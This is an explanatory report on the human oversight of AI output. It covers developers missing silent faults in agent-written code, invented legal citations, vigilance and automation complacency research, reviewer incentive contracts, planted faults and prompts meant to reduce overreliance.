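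Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the difference is time spent correcting the fault and testing the correction, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have found the rest. The successful participants also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking, so software that measures diligence by keystrokes would have rated them lower.

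### Where the checking stopped

One task was to add up what each member of a club owed, taking account of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. But if a tester enters a charge and an equal refund, the faulty code gives the full charge as the balance instead of zero.

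Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent fault. The table shows the stage at which the 43 unsuccessful attempts ended, with an example from the billing task.

| Where checking stopped | Attempts | What this would look like in the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 | Accepting the code because the tests passed |
| Made only general checks | 23 | Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to "check" its code |
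| Tested for a different problem | 5 | Trying a cancelled charge |
| Produced the revealing evidence but misread it | 5 | Seeing a balance above zero and not realising that it was wrong |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 | Changing how the code treats refunds, but incorrectly |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required tests, so laziness explains few of the misses. Two thirds of the unsuccessful attempts ended before the participant had asked how this particular code might be wrong and tested for it. A claims reviewer who only rereads the draft makes the same mistake. Asking which deductible applied on the date of the damage would be more useful, because the answer can contradict the draft.

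The five misread results show that the right evidence isn't always enough. A reviewer also has to know what a correct result would look like, and it helps to write down the expected figure before running the test or opening the record.

The difficulty of the fault mattered at least as much as who was looking for it. Nine of the 12 participants who met the billing fault fixed it. In another task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. Only a test with one class starting exactly when another ended would expose this, and one participant in 12 fixed it. Average confidence was only slightly lower in the timetable task (4.1) than in the billing task (4.5), despite the large difference in success. Because success varied so much between faults, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which six faults the researchers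 chose. Two thirds of the tasks also contained a fault, far more than most reviewers encounter.

Participants fixed 28% of silent faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two sets, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Participants then made additional checks as often as before, but more of those checks addressed the task's requirements, and they interpreted the results better. One participant, who had been sure of all three solutions, checked more thoroughly after learning that one had failed. This suggests that telling reviewers what they missed may help, but everyone received the feedback, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice alone.

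A visible failure may also sharpen attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, which may overstate the evidence. The 9% comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The two groups also met partly different tasks. In addition, participants fixed 39% of the silent faults that came before any visible failure in the same round. If the extra alertness simply wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, and there is no obvious reason for it to fall to 9%.

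### What people say about their own checking

Shortcuts like these also turn up in ordinary work. Dhanorkar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the same company. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task
- planning the work together with the agent
- watching the agent while it worked
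- reviewing the result afterwards

The developers rarely watched the agent at work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing afterwards, which they had found ways to shorten. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. Some judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

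Relying on tests can be reasonable. Some of the developers pointed out that it works as well as the tests do, and one argued that if people could guarantee that the tests captured exactly what the product manager or designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. People would then review the tests instead of the code, and the tests may be shorter and easier to understand. In the experiment with silent faults, however, the faults got through because of gaps in the tests, so somebody has to check what the tests leave out.

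Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers from a wider range of occupations for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. The workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. They said their critical thinking was moving from producing material towards verifying it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported thinking more critically.

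The survey can't show whether the confident people missed more faults, because nobody checked their work. Some of them may have been using AI for tasks it does well, in which case checking less was sensible. Self-report is good evidence of which shortcuts people take and why they consider them reasonable. For example, a log of overrides would not have revealed that developers judge the code by the plan. But self-report is poor evidence of how well the shortcuts work. People may not even know that they have stopped checking. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, several regular AI users said they had noticed this only when something went visibly wrong.

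In the experiment, participants' confidence hardly distinguished success from failure, but their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked did to some extent. Sixteen people fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a fault may itself make a person feel thorough. Differences between people's ratings meant little, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. An office might reasonably ask reviewers to mark the drafts they checked less carefully than usual and give those a second look, but it should not use these ratings to rank its reviewers.

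### Invented citations in court

Reviewers also miss faults that are quick to check, so more time alone may not solve much of the problem. A lawyer can find out within seconds whether a cited case exists. Lawyers have had good reason to check since 2023, when a judge in New York sanctioned two of them for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since identified 2,334 cases involving invented or otherwise false AI-generated material. Most involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

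The number of cases grew quickly. Langham (2026) lists 11 for the United States alone in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. The number seems to have fallen more recently. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

Some of this decline may disappear as more cases are found. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from today's total leaves about 940 for the same period, so roughly a quarter of those cases seem to have entered the database late. Even a real decline would not mean that lawyers have become better at checking. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, and does not consider the number of cases large. The database counts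 faults that got past the person filing and that somebody later noticed. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written citations, so the database does not provide a fault rate or a catch rate.

In some of the cases, people apparently believed the check had already been done. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose nonexistent citations appeared across eight filings. The lawyer thought the AI platform used the firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal database, and checked citations itself. Getting caught does not always prevent a repeat. Masnick reported in June 2026 on the blog Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more of them.

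A check this easy should not depend on a busy person remembering to do it. Free Law Project, the charity Hicks writes for, offers a service that lets software match every citation in a brief against more than 18 million real ones. A law firm could refuse to file anything until the software has run this check, just as the insurance office could block any letter that cites a nonexistent clause.

Such a block would leave in place the faults that take more work to catch. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* adds that newer models cite more cases per document, including lesser-known ones that can take longer to verify. The number of invented cases may therefore fall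 while the time needed to check a brief properly rises.

### The verification burden

Karen Feigh, who studies automated decision support at Georgia Tech, uses the term *verification burden* for the time and mental effort it takes to check whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. The Kansas Press Association republished Feigh's article from The Conversation as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Writers usually know when a piece is finished, but reviewers have no obvious point at which to stop, because they do not know whether a fault exists, where it might be or what form it would take.

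Finding a fault creates more work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they ask an agent to fix one thing, they feel they have to review all the code again, because the agent may have changed something else. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to correct mistakes that took more work to fix. Checking can also be discouraging, because hours of it may show only that nothing was wrong.

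Feigh is more careful than Wilkins (2026), who in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* takes Feigh's article as proof that checking wipes out the benefits of AI at work. The article cites a 2025 trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI while believing that it had made them faster, but coding agents have improved a great deal since. It also cites real gains in office work, and Feigh says the studies do not establish a loss in every case.

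The time needed for checking also depends on which faults the reviewer has to rule out. Suppose writing a claim decision by hand takes 25 minutes, including 15 to read the file. If the reviewer only has to compare four figures with the policy record, checking an AI draft takes perhaps three minutes and the office saves 22. If the reviewer has to rule out omissions, they need the 15 minutes to read the file, and correcting the faulty drafts may use up much of the other 10. eDiscovery Today's *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) outlines a similar argument by Joshua Yuvaraj that the bottleneck in serious legal work is the cost of verifying a text, not the speed of generating it.

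### Choosing how much to review

An office should first have software run every quick, mechanical check on every draft. It can then decide whether people should spend their time reviewing every output, only those with some warning sign (the exceptions), or a random sample.

American courts face a similar question when they decide whether somebody took reasonable care. As the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology explains, they often rely on the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Review prevents harm only if the reviewer catches the fault, so for an office the rule becomes

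review if: cost of one review < fault rate × catch rate × harm from one fault

The cost should include the time that colleagues lose to false alarms. The catch rate can come from planted faults.

The office needs a separate fault rate for each type of work, because an average can hide large differences. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described learning which things an agent gets wrong and which it almost always gets right. Fault rates also change when the AI system does, so a figure may be out of date within months.

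Suppose the insurance office's 1,000 drafts fall into three groups, a review takes six minutes and costs $4, and reviewers catch 60% of the faults in each group. The harm figures are invented and include wrong payments, complaints and legal costs.

| Claims | Drafts a day | Fault rate | Harm from one fault | Harm prevented by one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreens | 600 | 1% | $200 | $1.20 |
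| Water damage | 300 | 8% | $400 | $19 |
| Injuries | 100 | 20% | $3,000 | $360 |

Full review is clearly worthwhile for water damage and injuries, but for windscreens it costs more than three times the harm it prevents. Suppose, though, software can pick out 60 windscreen drafts with a warning sign, such as an unusually high repair price, and these contain three of the day's six windscreen faults. Their fault rate is 5%, so each review prevents $6 of harm on average and costs $4. The other 540 drafts can go out without review.

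This saves 54 hours of work a day and lets through about two more faulty windscreen decisions, at a cost of about $360. If the office uses the time to read injury files properly, and catches 80% of faulty injury decisions instead of 60%, four fewer go out, which prevents $12,000 of harm.

Averages are a poor guide where a single fault could be disastrous or impossible to undo. An agent's large payments, for example, need a check before the money leaves, even if almost all of them are correct. The law may also require a person to look at certain decisions, regardless of the arithmetic. If the office is unsure of a fault rate, as it will be with any new system, it should review everything at first and check less once it has data.

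Reviewing only the exceptions also misses silent faults, because they set off no warning. The office therefore needs to check a random sample of the 540 windscreen drafts that nobody reviews. Checking 30 a day slowly against the file would take about five of the 54 hours saved. The sample prevents very little harm directly, but it shows when the fault rate has changed. At $4 a review, reviewing all these drafts becomes worthwhile when about 3.3% are faulty, which is five faults in a week's sample of 150. At the current rate, the office would expect about one fault a week and would see five by chance less than once in ten years. Five faults in a week are therefore reason enough to bring back full review until somebody has found the cause.

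## Keeping attention when the output is nearly always right

The calculation for the insurance office assumed that reviewers catch 60% of faults however rare the faults are, which is probably too optimistic. If a better AI system cuts the office's fault rate from 5% to 1%, someone who reads 100 drafts a day meets about one fault instead of five, and several things may then lower the catch rate. The reviewer's attention may fade during a long spell of checking (the vigilance decrement). They may turn to other work because the system seems to be running well (complacency). They may also search less and want more evidence before flagging a fault because they hardly ever find one (the *low-prevalence effect*). An office that confuses these problems may choose the wrong remedy, such as giving more breaks to a reviewer who misses faults while answering email.

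### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, radar observers in British aircraft searched for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to care, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test, in which observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step.

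*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later studies, detection usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on observers' performance reduced or removed the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, points out that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Managers' reminders to check carefully will probably have no effect either.

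### Why detection falls

Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines during monitoring. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* contrasts two families of theory. Overload theories hold that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. The steeper fall in accuracy when people must also hold things in memory supports this view. Underload theories hold that watching demands so little that people respond automatically and their minds wander. An office would therefore lighten the work if it believed overload was the cause, or make it more interesting if it believed underload was.

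Changing expectations may by themselves explain much of the decline in detections. Observers often start out expecting more targets than there are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. *The vigilance decrement* cites a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies that supported this account. In signal detection terms, observers adopt a stricter criterion, so they need more evidence before they report a target, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') doesn't change. False alarms therefore fall along with correct detections.

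When people make almost no false alarms, the false-alarm rate has no room to fall, so this shift of criterion looks like a lower d'. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues avoided this problem with a reading task. Participants watched for words that named four-legged creatures, and for one group the researchers mixed in the names of other creatures as lures. Comparing responses to the targets and the lures, they found a shift of criterion and no loss of d'. Critics objected that Thomson's team had ignored much of the earlier evidence. A later experiment did find a loss of d', but Hemmerich and colleagues note that further studies with the same method found only a shift of criterion and more lapses, moments when attention fails altogether.

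The difference has some practical use for an office, because a break may cure lapses, but a reviewer whose criterion has drifted needs to hear about the faults that got through.

### From clocks to documents

A wrong deductible stays on the page until the reviewer moves on, unlike a double step on the clock, which is over in an instant. Breast screening is closer to office work in this respect, because specialists look at each woman's X-rays for as long as they like and take breaks when they choose. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the decisions of 360 specialists on 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 0.8% of them.

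As specialists worked through 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers they caught did not change. For most specialists, this meant about two hours of work. False alarms became rarer, with the share of women they wanted to call back falling from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% at the 200th woman. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In one arm of the trial, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both became faster and called back fewer women, which suggests that the pattern was not due to easier cases towards the end of a session.

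The result may not hold everywhere. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by more. But in an airport study, screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own breaks caught as many artificial threats as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes at a time.

Skilled people who set their own pace therefore seem largely able to avoid Mackworth's decline. It is less clear that claims reviewers can speed up as safely as the breast specialists did. An experienced specialist takes in a good deal from an X-ray at first glance, but a claims reviewer who saves 20 seconds a draft may do so by no longer opening the policy record, and so let a wrong deductible go out. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that patent examiners, who also review documents, search less, grant more patents and grant weaker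 ones when a promotion cuts the hours they have for each application.

### Complacency in the flight simulator

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who only had to watch, the people studied by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* had other work to do. Forty volunteers spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. When the system missed one, the volunteer had to notice it. The system's reliability stayed the same throughout for some volunteers and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

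Volunteers caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all the failures in both conditions, so they were able to see the failures but missed them when their attention was on the steering and the fuel. The constant condition also included people whose automation was unreliable throughout, which suggests that constant reliability can make people less attentive even when it is low. An AI system that gets one draft in 20 wrong, week after week, also has constant reliability.

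Failures in that experiment were more common than they are in office work. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People doing several tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early, so time on task and competing work can together make people miss failures.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the full results of the experiment in which 80 students flew a simulator with or without an automated aid. The aid announced most of the 100 events that needed a response and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed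 the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

They still did better overall.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Each failure of the aid took away about half a correct response, and each success added about an eighth of one. At those rates, the aid helps overall as long as it fails on fewer than about one event in five. This calculation assumes that all events are equally important, which is rarely true. If the 12 failures had happened during engine fires and the 88 successes during routine radio calls, the aid would not be worth using.

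The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They thought it failed about three times as often as it did, and they still didn't check the gauges. This is perhaps the most useful result for anyone planning a training course, because telling reviewers that AI makes mistakes may change very little.

### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a folk label that renames the problem instead of explaining it. After an accident, an investigator who knows which gauge mattered can call any pilot who didn't look at it complacent, and no evidence could show otherwise. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers measure complacency in controlled experiments and can predict when it will appear.

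The reply is convincing about the experimental effect. Competing tasks and constant reliability made people miss failures that they otherwise caught, whatever one calls that effect. But the objection holds for much everyday use of the word "complacency", because calling a reviewer complacent adds nothing to saying that they missed the fault unless somebody knows what they looked at.

Neville Moray further objected that to call someone complacent, one has to show that they checked less often than they should have. Nobody can look at everything all the time, so a sensible person looks less often at things that seldom go wrong, and will occasionally miss a failure even when dividing their attention as well as anyone could. The objection applies especially to the 1996 experiment, because it is unclear how often people should check automation that has never yet failed.

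The insurance office can roughly calculate the right amount of checking. Reviewing a windscreen claim costs $4 and prevents $1.20 of harm, so skimming windscreen drafts saves the office money. Reviewing an injury claim prevents about $360 of harm, so skimming those drafts is a problem. The office can record how often reviewers open the claim file and compare the rates across types of claim. If reviewers open the file for only one injury claim in ten, they are checking too little, whatever the habit is called.

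### When faults are rare

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, can appear in the first minute of work and without any competing task. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Professionals show the effect too. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped X-rays with known diagnoses into a breast clinic's ordinary work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those X-rays, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a test where half the women had cancer.

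Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the leading explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say "yes". Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') stays about the same. *The vigilance decrement* recounts a 1969 experiment that fits this explanation well. People looked for a slightly larger disc in a row of six, and between 2% and 36% of the rows contained one. When larger discs were more common, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms.

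Part of this shift is sensible. When faults are rare, a slightly odd draft is more likely to be sound, so the best criterion is more lenient. The office's reviewer has a d' of 2.0 and acts as if a miss did about four times as much harm as a false alarm. If the fault rate falls from 5% to 1% and the reviewer adjusts the criterion to match, the catch rate falls from 60% to 28%. The number of faulty drafts that go out still falls, from 20 a day to about seven, but customers see only a threefold improvement when the AI has improved fivefold. And if the reviewer was already letting too many doubtful drafts through, as seems likely where a fault can lead to a lawsuit, the adjusted criterion will be too lenient as well.

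For AI-drafted documents, the evidence is more indirect. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which is usually when a fault is least likely. In most experiments on checking AI output, a quarter or more of the output was faulty. If reviewers miss a larger share of faults in documents when faults are rare, as happens with X-rays, those experiments overstate the share they would catch in an office with a fault rate of 1%.

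### Breaks, rotation and protected time

Regulations require people to pause every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening. The breast-screening results suggest that experts who pace themselves don't need such limits, which may do some harm. After a break, the number of women the specialists called back rose again, but they didn't find more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting specialists work without interruption for as long as they choose.

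An office can reasonably let reviewers stop when they like. A fixed limit makes more sense when reviewers can't control the pace, for example when they watch an agent's actions live. Breaks need not be long, since a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection in a 1958 laboratory study.

Rotation has less direct evidence. Moving a reviewer from water damage to injury claims after an hour may work like one of Mackworth's interruptions. But the reviewer may know less about injuries, and subject knowledge matters a great deal for catching silent faults. The office could rotate people among the types of claim they know, and compare their catch rates before and after a change.

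Removing competing tasks seems to offer the most benefit for the effort of these measures. In the 1993 experiment, it raised the share of failures detected from 33% to nearly 100%, although a failure on a gauge is easier to see than an overlooked exclusion. In an office, this means setting aside hours when reviewers only review, with phones off and inboxes closed. A target for the number of drafts per hour also competes for attention, so protecting reviewers' time while keeping the target removes only some of the competition.

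### Planting faults to keep people looking

If people look harder when faults are more common, an office can plant faults in the drafts they review. This raises the fault rate reviewers see without making the work sent to customers any worse, and it also lets the office measure the catch rate. Suppose 1% of the office's 1,000 daily drafts are faulty before any faults are planted, and the reviewer adjusts the criterion to the fault rate they see, as in the earlier calculation.

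| Planted faults a day | Fault rate the reviewer meets | Predicted catch rate | Natural faults that go out, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 28% | 7 |
| 10 | 2% | 41% | 6 |
| 42 | 5% | 60% | 4 |

The 42 planted faults take about four hours to review, at a cost of $168. The stricter criterion also produces about 35 more false alarms a day, which take three hours of a colleague's time. Together, these bring the cost of each additional natural fault the reviewer catches to around $90, not counting the work of writing the planted faults. That is good value for injury claims, where a fault does $3,000 of harm. But the whole table depends on a theory of how reviewers adjust, and only a trial in the office would show whether they adjust that way.

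Planted faults also let the office tell reviewers at once whether they caught one. This kind of feedback was one of the few things that stopped the decline in the performance of Mackworth's observers. The programmers who did better after a visible failure did so only briefly, so a single reminder may wear off quickly.

Training may also provide some of the benefit with less effort. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. A new reviewer could therefore practise on closed claims with a fault in every third draft before starting on the real queue. An office should not make the AI system itself less reliable to keep reviewers alert, because it would then have to find the extra faults, whereas it can remove any that it plants.

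### Paying people to stay vigilant

A reviewer does the checking, but the benefit goes mostly to the office and its customers. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon at the Wharton School have worked out that, as a result, motivating people to check an AI system costs more as the system becomes more reliable. They call this the *human–AI contracting paradox*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the argument in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of their own.

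The model runs as follows. The employer can't see how carefully someone checks, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. Effort increases the reviewer's income only when the AI has made a mistake and the reviewer catches it. In a simple version where the reviewer either checks carefully or not at all, checking pays if

fault rate × catch rate × bonus > cost of the effort

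Suppose that careful checking catches 60% of faults and that the effort of checking one draft is worth $1 to the reviewer.

| Fault rate | Smallest bonus per correct draft | Total bonuses for 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33 | $33,000 |
| 1% | $167 | $166,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,667 | $1,666,000 |

The bonus is so expensive because nearly all of it rewards the AI's work. At a fault rate of 1%, a reviewer who forwards every draft unread still earns 99% of the possible bonuses. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate schemes have the same problem if they depend only on whether outputs are correct. Random spot checks and comparisons between colleagues both fail for this reason. The required pay may grow more slowly under such schemes, but it still grows without limit as faults become rarer.

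The proof assumes that pay for a task can't fall below zero. An employer that could fine people for missed faults would spend far less, since there would be few fines. But at a fault rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $1,667 for each missed fault, and few people would take the job.

No office will pay these bonuses either, so checking will probably lapse. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a rational firm might instead delay using the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. For low-stakes work, accepting the failures openly seems better than paying for a review that nobody really performs.

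Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for each planted fault they catch. The employer decides how common planted faults are, so the reward for checking no longer depends on how good the AI is. If ten drafts in every 1,000 contain a planted fault, a bonus of $167 per catch makes careful checking worthwhile. The reviewer catches about six of the ten, so the employer pays about $1,000 per 1,000 drafts whether the natural fault rate is 5% or 0.1%.

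They tested this idea only with simulated workers, who care about nothing but money and effort and know the AI's fault rate exactly. Many real reviewers take pride in their work or fear being blamed, so they may check for much less money than the model implies. They may also be wrong about the fault rate, as Skitka's students were, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that such misjudgements help determine whether a better AI leads to better joint results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) ran an experiment with real people and found that well-targeted bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the bonuses also increased mental load, people completed fewer tasks, and some relied less on the AI even where it was clearly better.

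The simple model also leaves out false alarms. A claims reviewer who flags every draft would collect the bonus for every planted fault, so the office should pay it only when the reviewer identifies the fault.

Besides raising pay, the office can reduce the effort on the other side of the inequality. If opening the policy record beside the draft cuts the effort of a check from $1 to 25 cents, the bonus needed falls by three quarters. Cachon similarly concludes in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

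## Designing the reviewer's task

Besides making inspection easier, an office can change what the reviewer sees first, which questions the screen shows, which passages it marks and what the reviewer has to do after finding a fault. Most of these changes cost little once the software includes them. But several mainly shift the reviewer's criterion, so people flag more or fewer drafts without getting better at telling faulty ones from sound ones.

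### Deciding before or after seeing the draft

People who see a figure before settling on their own tend to end up near it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' unaided estimates with those they gave after seeing an AI's. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, they averaged 0.51. At that rate, a claims reviewer who would have estimated a repair at $4,000 would settle on about $5,000 after seeing an AI figure of $6,000. The experts' estimates moved towards the AI's whether or not the AI's was better, and moved further under time pressure. Anchoring may also be why the wrong mark still had some effect in the experiment with Greek teachers, who all saw it before choosing their own.

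One way to keep reviewers from simply deferring to the AI is to have them decide before they see its answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) tested this with people reading medical images. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors could use the AI's opinion from the start. Others first worked out their own answers with ordinary reference works, then saw the AI's opinion and revised.

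| | AI's opinion first | Doctor's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did score about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference is significant. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so agreeing with it was usually a good idea in this trial. The trial had no planted faults, so it can't show how many more faults people catch if they answer first.

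Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's suggestions do seem to hold on to their correct answers. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that few correct answers became wrong after doctors saw the suggestions. Doctors with the AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it. But the AI alone did so in 77.1% of cases, so the doctors also left a lot of its good advice unused.

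Everett and colleagues found that the AI also anchored on the doctor's answers, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering them. In a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not. An office that wants two independent opinions should therefore let the AI finish its draft before giving it the reviewer's view.

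Reading the source first may bring some of the benefit without a written answer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of four products, in either order. The summaries swayed people more when they came before the reviews, whereas the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Asking claims reviewers whether the draft affects their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal much. (An opinion about a dog leash has no right answer, so this experiment measured influence and not missed faults.)

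Seeing an answer also discourages people from admitting that they can't tell. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. People answered more questions and got fewer of them right, even when they were paid for accuracy. An "unsure" button is probably more useful before the reviewer sees the draft than after.

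If the insurance office's reviewers read injury files anyway, writing down a provisional decision might add about a minute, as it did for the doctors. At the office's rate of $4 for six minutes, the extra minute would cost $67 a day for 100 injury claims. Catching one more faulty injury decision about every nine weeks would cover that cost. For windscreen claims, the extra minute would cost more than half as much as the $1.20 of harm that a whole review prevents.

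### Questions that force thought

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI, including checklists and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced *overreliance* (here, accepting wrong AI output) compared with explanations alone, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

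Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on longer work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising meeting minutes. For each task, the AI supplied a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through one of four screens, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

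| Screen | People | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

People given the assumptions prompt accepted faulty work least often and people given the what-if prompt most often, and the difference between them was statistically significant. Workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, so Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance without adding to the workload. However, neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt, so part of the difference may have arisen because the what-if prompt made people accept more faulty work. People who answered both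 prompts found them the most helpful, but did not catch significantly more faults.

An adjusted analysis in the same paper seems to show the opposite. In it, people with the assumptions prompt had less than half the odds of accurate feedback of people without a prompt (odds ratio 0.45), although their raw accuracy was the highest of the four groups. Tasks with planted faults also appear easier than sound ones in this analysis, although raw accuracy was lower on the faulty tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the model accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, in which case the assumptions prompt did beat having no prompt. Until somebody checks this, the experiment is weak evidence that such prompts help.

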